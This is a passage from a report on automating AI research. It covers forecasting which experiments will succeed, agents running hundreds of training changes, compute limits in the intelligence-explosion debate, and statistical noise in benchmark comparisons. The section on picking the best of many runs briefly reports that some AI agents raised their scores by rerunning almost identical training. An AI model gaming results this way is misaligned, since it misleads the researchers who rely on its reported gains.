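|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100% | 10% | 10 | 0% |
| 80% | 40% | 18% | 5.5 | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3.3 | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 2.8 | 50% |

With the 80/40 filter, each success uses up 12.5 ideas instead of ten. This doesn't matter to a team whose AI system can write thousands of proposals, as long as good ideas are interchangeable. But losing good ideas is a serious problem if one of them is worth more than all the others, especially if the filter favours ideas that resemble past successes.

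For each success, the filter saves 4.5 trials but requires 12.5 judgements. If new ideas take no effort to generate, the filter saves effort overall only when judging an idea takes less than about 36% of the effort of trying one.

### Forecasts by experts and by models

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model could predict which of two competing methods from a conference paper had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and connected it to a tool that searches earlier papers. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

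Twenty-five researchers in language processing provided a human comparison, with five judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight raises the human score to 27. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and luck could account for much of the seven-pair difference between the majority vote and the system. The result is stronger evidence that quick expert forecasts are poor than that the system's are much better.

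A model can do well on such a test by remembering the answer, so Wen and colleagues took several precautions:

- At least one idea in every test pair came out after June 1, 2024, the end of GPT-4.1's training data, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date.
- The descriptions of the ideas left out all results.
- Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not noticeably mislead the system.
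- They used a language model to suggest 289 other shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea. For 255 of them, accuracy stayed at 62% or higher on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The system also predicted whether new ideas would beat their baselines in unpublished projects from the Stanford study of AI-generated ideas, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the test is too small to establish whether the system beats chance. It is still the most relevant test, because conference papers mostly report new methods that beat their baselines.

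A much smaller model can learn the same task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained one with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. It also reached 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without special training. But its training and test ideas came from the same years, so the test did not show whether it could forecast later work. On papers from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, its accuracy fell to 46%, level with GPT-5. (Models had to choose correctly with the two ideas shown in both orders, so chance is again 25%.) A version trained to reason before answering scored 49% on those papers, but its reasons were often worthless. For example, it would prefer an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

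Researchers must decide daily whether a particular change will improve a particular model and by how much, which is a different problem from choosing between two finished methods. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight old data science competitions. Five leading models predicted the score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes. The team estimated that always picking the change Opus 5.5 ranked highest would capture about 70% of the gain from the best one.

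A filter that was right about 82% of good ideas and 82% of bad ones would raise a 10% hit rate to 34%. That is probably too optimistic for real research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and that mixture may be easier to sort than ideas that are all meant to help. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's predictions explaining 81% of the variation on one and 2% on another. All five models underestimated how much the ideas would change the score, which matters if most of the value lies in a few large gains.

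Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much better models could get at predicting experimental results. They had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments in their tests of experimental taste, and they reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure the random variation that no forecaster can predict. The models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of assuming that the last score will repeat and the best accuracy possible given that variation.

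Records of past experiments seem to improve predictions more than longer reasoning does. Wang and colleagues gave language models records of earlier experiments in the same set-up and asked them to rank unseen changes. The average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one set-up, the weakest of 13 models ranked changes better with records than the strongest did without them. Longer reasoning raised one model's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 with little reasoning. When an agent had 24 trials to improve a small language model, records increased the best gain it found by 16%.

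Records from other set-ups also helped, though less, and the predictor has to be able to interpret them. In the Muon case, the statistical method predicted a gain because similar changes had worked elsewhere. Claude Opus 5, given no records, only a description of Nanochat's existing recipe, predicted a loss of 0.035, almost exactly the true figure. *MLE-World* (2026), which describes a small model trained to predict whether machine learning programs will run and how they will score, similarly warns that the record of a similar program rarely shows why a new one will fail, since changing one line can cause a different error.

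### Trying hundreds of changes

The alternative to better forecasts is to try nearly everything. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent run his autoresearch loop on a small language model for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the changes cut its training time by about 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours according to swyx's *Autoresearch* (2026). This speedup is good evidence that the changes together were a real improvement, but not that each of them was.

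Just under 3% of the trials succeeded, or one in 35. A person would soon lose patience with that rate, but each training run lasted five minutes, so each success took only about three hours on one processor. The improvements were adjustments to settings such as the optimizer's constants, the parameters' starting values and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from memorising its data). Karpathy was surprised that the agent found so many in a program he had already tuned by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

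The nanoGPT speedrun shows what people have achieved in a similar setting. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records brought the time down from about 45 minutes to under two. One early entrant invented the Muon optimizer for the contest. It cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Records set with the help of AI have brought smaller improvements. Two of them replaced slow loops with faster library calls and merged two operations into one, each for a gain of about 1%.

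METR interviewed two of the leading human contributors, who together set 25 of the records. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them tried some 30 ideas over about three days of a Christmas break, and only one idea worked, for a gain of 3.1%. Another record came from a published method that gave no benefit until a chance adjustment to the learning rate. An agent that tried the method only once would have counted it as a failure. The share of ideas that work therefore depends on the effort put into each trial as well as on the ideas themselves.

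Neither contributor thought experience had helped them find improvements faster, because as their intuition improved, the remaining ideas got harder. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

### Shallow and deep improvements

If one agent can find 20 improvements in two days, ten agents might not find 200, and METR's "apple-picking" model explains why. Improvements are like apples at different heights on a tree. Agents pick the low ones quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones, while people can reach every height but work more slowly. Agents therefore do better than people on a small budget. As the budget grows, they run out of low apples, and a second agent of the same kind finds little that the first missed. The best plan is to spend on agents first and then on people, until more capable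 agents can reach higher apples.

One way to measure an agent is by its expenditure horizon, which METR defines as the budget at which the agent makes as much progress as people would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR estimated the horizon for six models on the speedrun. It put the human work needed for a 1% speedup at about 16 hours, or $2,500, based on the interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It started the agents from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 processors available. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup that METR could reproduce by rerunning their solutions, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave horizons of $2,300 and $3,300.

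Much of the agents' work was shallow. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. He admired one change, in which GPT-5.5 used its logs to find that loading data was slowing training and rewrote that part of the program.

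The dollar figures are rough. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% speedup, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The comparison also favours people, because METR included the agents' computing costs, which were most of their spending, but left out the contributors' computing costs. More capable models have since replaced all six. The figures do support the shape of the curve. Even for the best models, each doubling of the budget bought roughly the same small gain, while METR found that people's cost per 1% had stayed about the same for more than a year.

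It is also not clear that people find highly original ideas very often. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 solutions from their tests by how original they were. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Most of the experts' solutions combined known components, and 8% changed the structure of one. AI models very rarely made such structural changes before GPT-5.6 Sol, but have made them more often since. This fits the idea that newer models can find somewhat more original solutions. The experts' results also suggest that people working to a short deadline rarely produce inventions like Muon, whereas the speedrun had 38 contributors and two years to produce them.

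### When trying can replace predicting

Predicting which ideas will work matters little when trials are cheap. At $2.50 per processor-hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used, autoresearch's 35 five-minute trials per success cost about $7. The 80/40 filter would reduce the 35 trials to 18 and save less than $4. The filter would be worth using only if judging each idea cost less than about eight cents.

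The same filter is valuable at a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter runs each used 16 processors for about three days. At the same hit rate and hourly price, a success at that size would cost about $100,000, and the filter would save nearly half of that. These models are still small. A laboratory can afford very few full trials of the largest models, and each trial takes a long time.

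Researchers usually compromise by trying many ideas on small models and repeating only the best on a large one. The small experiments are usually a better filter than anyone's opinion. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, seven modifications scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and completed training at 3 billion, where all seven still scored above it. But their order changed. The modification ranked seventh at the smaller size came first, and Softpick dropped from first to sixth. Some of this reshuffling is probably chance, since each modification had only one run at the larger size. HybridNorm, second at the smaller size, could not be trained at the larger one.

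Trying changes in bulk also requires a score that a program can compute in minutes. The speedrun and autoresearch have one by design. When researchers have to build their own measure of progress, blind search becomes riskier, because an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that improve the measure without improving the model. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of their tasks, and the two models they tried became about half as efficient at choosing experiments. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

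More compute would let researchers settle by experiment some questions that now call for a forecast. Free and correct code has already done this for small models. The experiments also leave records, including records of failures, which improved the forecasts most in the study by Wang and colleagues. A laboratory that runs thousands of small trials therefore gets better at predicting the next one, provided that it keeps the results and the new set-up is not too different from the old. But it cannot be certain from small trials alone which of several promising changes deserves the one large run it has the compute for.

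## Waiting for experiments that need scarce compute

Simple arithmetic gives the length of a large run. Training a language model takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Here an operation is one addition or multiplication, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

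Researchers train most models on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, eight of them can train a small model overnight, but take three weeks to train a model with seven times as many parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on 8 GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | about 10 hours | 83 |
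| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | about 21 days | 4,083 |

The larger model also trains on seven times as much text, so it takes 49 times as long. Leading models are far bigger. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final training run took 2.79 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Eight GPUs would need about 40 years for the DeepSeek run and 440 years for the Llama run.

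Laboratories avoid such waits by using thousands of GPUs at once. The 7-billion-parameter run would take eight hours if 512 GPUs split the work perfectly. In practice it takes longer, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the values the previous one produced, so the GPUs must keep exchanging results. The run still costs about $10,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and nobody else can use the 512 GPUs while it runs.

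### Too few processors and too many steps

Total compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. A team with 64 GPUs has about 560,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for 137 of the 7-billion-parameter runs or about 6,700 of the small ones. If it repeats each large run with three seeds to check that results aren't due to chance, it can test only about 45 ideas at that size.

Even the leading laboratories have more experiments than their GPUs can run. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed capacity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and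 other training that did not directly produce a released model.

The supply of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, but the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continue, a laboratory with a constant share of the world's chips can run more experiments of a given size each year but fewer at the size of the newest models.

Serial dependence, where researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next, is a separate limit. Suppose a team has to choose an optimizer, then a mixture of training data, then a learning rate, with four options for each, and the best choice at each step depends on the earlier ones. Working in sequence, the team needs 12 runs in three rounds, which takes about 31 hours with the 1-billion-parameter model and 32 GPUs. To get the answer in one round, it has to run all 64 combinations at once, which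 takes about 10 hours on 512 GPUs. That is three times as fast but uses 16 times as many GPUs. With ten such decisions, there would be more than a million combinations.

Even that calculation assumes that the team can list its options beforehand. Often the first result suggests an experiment that nobody had thought of, and no number of GPUs could have run it earlier. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make this objection to a standard economic model of research in which a sudden influx of researchers produces almost immediate progress. They argue that even unlimited numbers of the best researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI systems that help build their successors and similarly finds that, once research output is high enough, the length of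 a development cycle limits how fast the gains can compound.

### Smaller experiments

The usual way to avoid the wait is to experiment on small models. A laboratory can do 49 runs of a 1-billion-parameter model with the compute needed for one run at 7 billion. It can also save compute by replacing other parts of the experiment. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) gives two examples: fine-tuning a finished model on mathematical text instead of including that text in its original training, and measuring the loss instead of performance on a task. Each replacement adds an assumption that researchers can check only with an experiment that uses more compute.

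How well results from small training runs carry over to large models depends partly on how researchers set up the small runs. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses more than 20,000 training runs to compare how small and large models rank sets of training data. When the small models trained at their standard learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. At learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. Much of the disagreement was therefore an accidental difficulty, which lowering the learning rate removed without using more compute.

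A model can still be too small to stand in for a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) examines how changes in training data affect models of different sizes. Small models mostly predicted the effects on large ones, but models 370 times smaller than the large ones often did not.

Some ideas also look worse in small experiments than they are. Multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that saves memory, came out in 2019. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of training a model to reason step by step, which would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2. The opposite error is common too. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look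 good at large scale".

Other ideas help models of every size but help large ones more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with 10^15 operations, an LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it would have needed 26 times as much. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the factor would exceed 20,000, but that figure is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude from very small experiments. A laboratory that ran only the smallest test would have picked the right design but badly underestimated its advantage at larger scales.

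### Stopping early, running in parallel and writing faster code

A researcher can also stop a run once it looks unpromising. Testing ten ideas at 7 billion parameters would take about 213 days on eight GPUs. If the researcher stops the eight weakest after a fifth of their training, the total falls to 77 days. However, the ranking of the ideas may change later in training. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, which usually makes the loss drop, so a run that keeps a high rate for longer can look worse until near the end. The five-minute limit in autoresearch is also a form of early stopping, and it favoured small models that learn quickly.

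Running experiments in parallel helps only if some processors are idle. If eight GPUs do four of the 10-hour runs one after another, the results arrive after about 10, 21, 31 and 42 hours. If the four runs share the GPUs, all the results arrive after about 42 hours, and the researcher can't use the first result to change the fourth experiment.

Faster code shortens every run without changing what it measures, provided that the new code does the same calculation. The example runs' rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second is already about 40% of what an Nvidia H100 can theoretically achieve at the precision commonly used for training, so perfect code could make them at most 2.5 times as fast. Better algorithms can speed up training more because they change the calculation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between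 2019 and 2026.

### Where AI agents shorten the wait

Coding agents help most directly with making code faster, since they can measure a program's speed and check its output within minutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut language models' training time by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help more with this kind of optimisation than with new model designs, which take more compute to test.

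Agents also make small experiments much easier. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that a small experiment mostly requires time to code it. Better debugging helps with large runs too, because a run that fails because of a bug uses compute and produces no result. The researchers were less certain that many small experiments could replace a large one.

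Monitoring training runs was among the uses of agents that grew most noticeably at OpenAI between January and August 2026. Agents have also taken over much of the troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. An agent that notices a failed run at night saves the GPU-hours the run would have wasted by morning. There is little evidence yet on how well agents decide when to stop or adjust a run, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes data on their effectiveness at monitoring and troubleshooting as limited.

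When each run depends on the result of the one before, agents can shorten the gaps between runs but not the runs themselves. A person who works office hours might complete one 10-hour run a day, while an agent that reads each result and starts the next run immediately can complete more than two. If a run takes 21 days, avoiding a half-day gap saves only about 2% of the time.

Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so the record does not show how much agents contributed. Agents also use compute. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would pay for almost three of the 1-billion-parameter runs. The compute the agents used would probably cover fewer runs than that, because customer prices presumably include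 a profit.

### How far labour can replace compute

If AI multiplies the amount of research labour, the effect on progress depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists often describe such a trade-off with this production function:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the pace of research, *L* is research labour by people or AI, and *C* is research compute, each measured relative to its current level. The share *a* is the weight of labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about *σ*% more compute per unit of labour.

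When *σ* is below 1, labour and compute are complements. Each needs the other, and extra labour on fixed compute eventually achieves almost nothing. When *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. At exactly 1, where *ρ* is zero, the formula becomes Y = L^a × C^(1−a). There is then no ceiling, but each further gain takes more labour. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula gives these results:

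| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At *σ* = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, so ten times the labour has the same effect as making half of a project ten times faster. The value of *σ* matters moderately for the first tenfold increase in labour and far more for predictions about millions of AI researchers.

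### An estimate from laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024, a period when AI still did little of the research. If *w* is the wage and *r* the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should follow

ln(C/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

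The slope of this line, which estimates *σ*, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments require more compute as the models grow. In a second specification, they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute for training a leading model. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

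The two specifications give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the period, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute rather than wages. The first specification uses the price of a single operation, which fell sharply relative to wages. In this specification, laboratories bought more compute as it became cheaper, as they would if compute and labor were substitutes. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because leading models grew so fast. In this specification, laboratories spent a growing share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

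Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods.

| Data | σ with compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the last row, which uses a different way of calculating prices, has a value of 0.89. This is below 1, so even the first specification no longer implies that labour and compute are substitutes.

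The second specification has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the data could not show whether a laboratory ran fewer of them as their price rose. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may define research differently.

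Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. Economic models of AI progress often leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, covers AI labour replacing human labour but leaves limits on experimental compute to future research.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

The value of *σ* matters most in the debate about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Sceptics point out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If *σ* were also 0.7 in AI research, even unlimited labour could make progress only about six times as fast.

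Tom Davidson argues against this conclusion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first objects to borrowing the number from manufacturing studies, which typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

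Davidson also thinks a ceiling of six is implausibly low. With abundant labour, a laboratory could design each experiment far more carefully, stop failing ones sooner, optimise all its software and learn more from small runs. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. He considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, so he thinks *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases his estimate of the ceiling on such examples and conversations with researchers, not on measurements, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

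Davidson next argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same GPUs can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

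Finally, there may be several ways to improve AI, and progress can continue if at least one of them avoids the compute limit. If experiments on new model designs require too much compute, a laboratory might still advance by improving its data or the software that lets a model use tools.

### Replies to Davidson

Josephson replies that the meaning of a "small" experiment has changed. A run on hundreds of H100s is small next to the training of a leading model, but it uses far more compute than most researchers could get a few years earlier. Progress may therefore have continued because mid-sized experiments kept growing. Over the past decade, laboratories have managed with experiments that are small relative to their best models, but they have never had to work with a fixed amount of compute, so their record doesn't show that they could.

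Josephson also argues that the value of the best advances becomes clear only at scale. His team combined three improvements that work at any size, which made a 165-million-parameter model about 3.5 times as efficient, whereas he puts the gain from the Transformer at 10 to 50 times or more for large models. But the Transformer doesn't fit this argument well, because Gundlach and colleagues found that it had a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at a scale that a single modern GPU can reach in seconds. The advantage grew much larger with scale, but researchers did not need large experiments to see that the Transformer was promising.

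The same comparison supports a different objection, which Epoch AI develops. If a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow, then some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from more training compute. That part would stop if hardware were fixed, however many researchers there were. The objection is weaker for progress from better data, which may account for much of the total.

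Compute can also slow progress without imposing a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill assume *σ* = 1 and estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of laboratories' research spending. Labour's weight is then one third, not the half in the table above, and ten times the labour makes progress only 2.2 times as fast. An intelligence explosion requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. Several of their estimates meet that condition when compute is ignored, but accounting for compute cuts every estimate to a third of its value, and none then meets it. The estimates are based on software becoming about three times as efficient each year. If Epoch AI's newer guess of ten times is right, the estimates should roughly double, which makes up for much of the reduction.

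After these replies, the two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as an increase of at least 100,000 times in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without new hardware. He gives it a 10 to 40% chance. Epoch AI's essay expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives software progress of that size about a 15% chance. Neither side expects compute to stop progress soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

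Serial dependence between experiments is harder to fit into this debate because the production function has no term for time. Efficient algorithms and careful design reduce the number and length of the runs, but even a laboratory with unlimited labour has to wait for a result before acting on it. The wait matters little if small experiments of an hour each are enough, but a great deal if every important step needs a run of several weeks.

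Laboratories could measure some of this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly using AI labour to reduce the cost. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Outside researchers can test how well results carry over between small and medium models, but only an organisation that can afford a frontier training run can test whether they carry over to the largest ones.

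## Telling a real improvement from noise and confounds

When a new method beats the baseline, the cause may be chance or a confound instead of a better method. Researchers check for both with a fairly standard procedure:

1. Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method.
2. Train both with several seeds.
3. Calculate how far apart chance alone could put the scores, and show this range as error bars.
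4. Test the finished models on held-out data, which nobody used for training or for any decision along the way.
5. Check for contamination, meaning test questions or answers that slipped into the training data.

Steps 2 and 3 deal with noise. The other steps are on the list because each deals with a confound that has misled many people before.

### How far apart chance can put two scores

A test score is an estimate, because a test has a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

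SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is the typical distance between that score and what the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a model that answers 60% of 500 questions correctly, it is 2.2 percentage points. If two such models are tested on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.1 points. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That takes about two standard errors, so the scores must differ by about 6 points.

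Both models usually answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Comparing their answers question by question reduces the noise, which then depends only on the questions that exactly one model gets right. If those make up 10% of the 500, a difference of about 3 points is enough to distinguish from noise. Researchers who save every answer can therefore detect a gap half as large as they could from the totals alone, without adding questions.

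Training adds noise of its own through the seed. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the scores across seeds (their typical distance from the average), and *d* the true gain from the new method. To have an 80% chance of finding the gain significant, each method needs about this many runs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

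| True gain, in seed standard deviations | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.25 | about 250 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The smallest run counts are slightly too low, because the formula assumes the researcher already knows *s*.

Few comparisons come near these numbers. In PreTrainBench, a December 2026 benchmark, two AI agents' three-run averages differ by 0.9 points. The standard error of such a difference is 0.82*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent, so 0.9 points is significant only if *s* is below about 0.56 points. If *s* has to be estimated from those six runs alone, the limit falls to 0.4 points. Such a small spread would be surprising, because an agent can choose a different approach in each run. In Sundial, two batch sizes with one run each differ by 0.0185, which is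 significant only if *s* is below about 0.007.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues found that the parameters' random starting values are only one source of noise, and that how the data is split into training and test sets often matters more. They recommended varying as many sources of noise as possible between runs, because changing only the starting values makes a result look more certain than it is.

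### Picking the best of many runs

Reporting the best score from ten runs of the same method inflates the result by about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with about 0.85 for three runs and 2.5 for a hundred. Researchers seldom do this on purpose. More often they adjust the method between runs, keep the version that scores highest, and compare it with a baseline that had one run. If the adjustments do nothing, that is the same as picking the best of several identical runs. AI agents can inflate their results this way too, and some have raised their scores by rerunning almost identical training.

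Trying many ideas also produces false improvements. If each of 19 useless modifications has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 62% chance that at least one will. When few ideas work, a larger share of the apparent improvements are false. Suppose a team tries 100 ideas, of which 10 are real improvements, and its test detects 80% of the real ones and passes 5% of the useless ones. On average, the team finds 8 real improvements and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of its discoveries are wrong. If it uses so few seeds that the test detects only 20% of the real improvements, it finds 2 real ones and still 4.5 false ones.

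The team can filter out most of the false improvements by repeating the first test with new seeds on only the 12.5 ideas that passed. About 6.4 real improvements and 0.2 false ones then remain. This second round takes an eighth as many runs as the first. The new runs also remove the best-of-ten bonus, because nobody has selected them for their scores.

### Reasoning gains that vanished on retesting

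Noise can be large even without retraining. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers each time it is run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this noise in small models trained to solve mathematics problems step by step. They ran nine models on the same tests 20 times, changing only the random seed. One test, the 2024 AIME, is an American mathematics exam for school students with 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. They describe the spread between runs as 5 to 15 points, though most of the standard deviations in their later results are between 3 and 8. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

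They then retested models whose creators had claimed gains from reinforcement learning, using the same software for all and the best settings for each. The table gives the average and standard deviation of ten runs, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
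| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model)** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |

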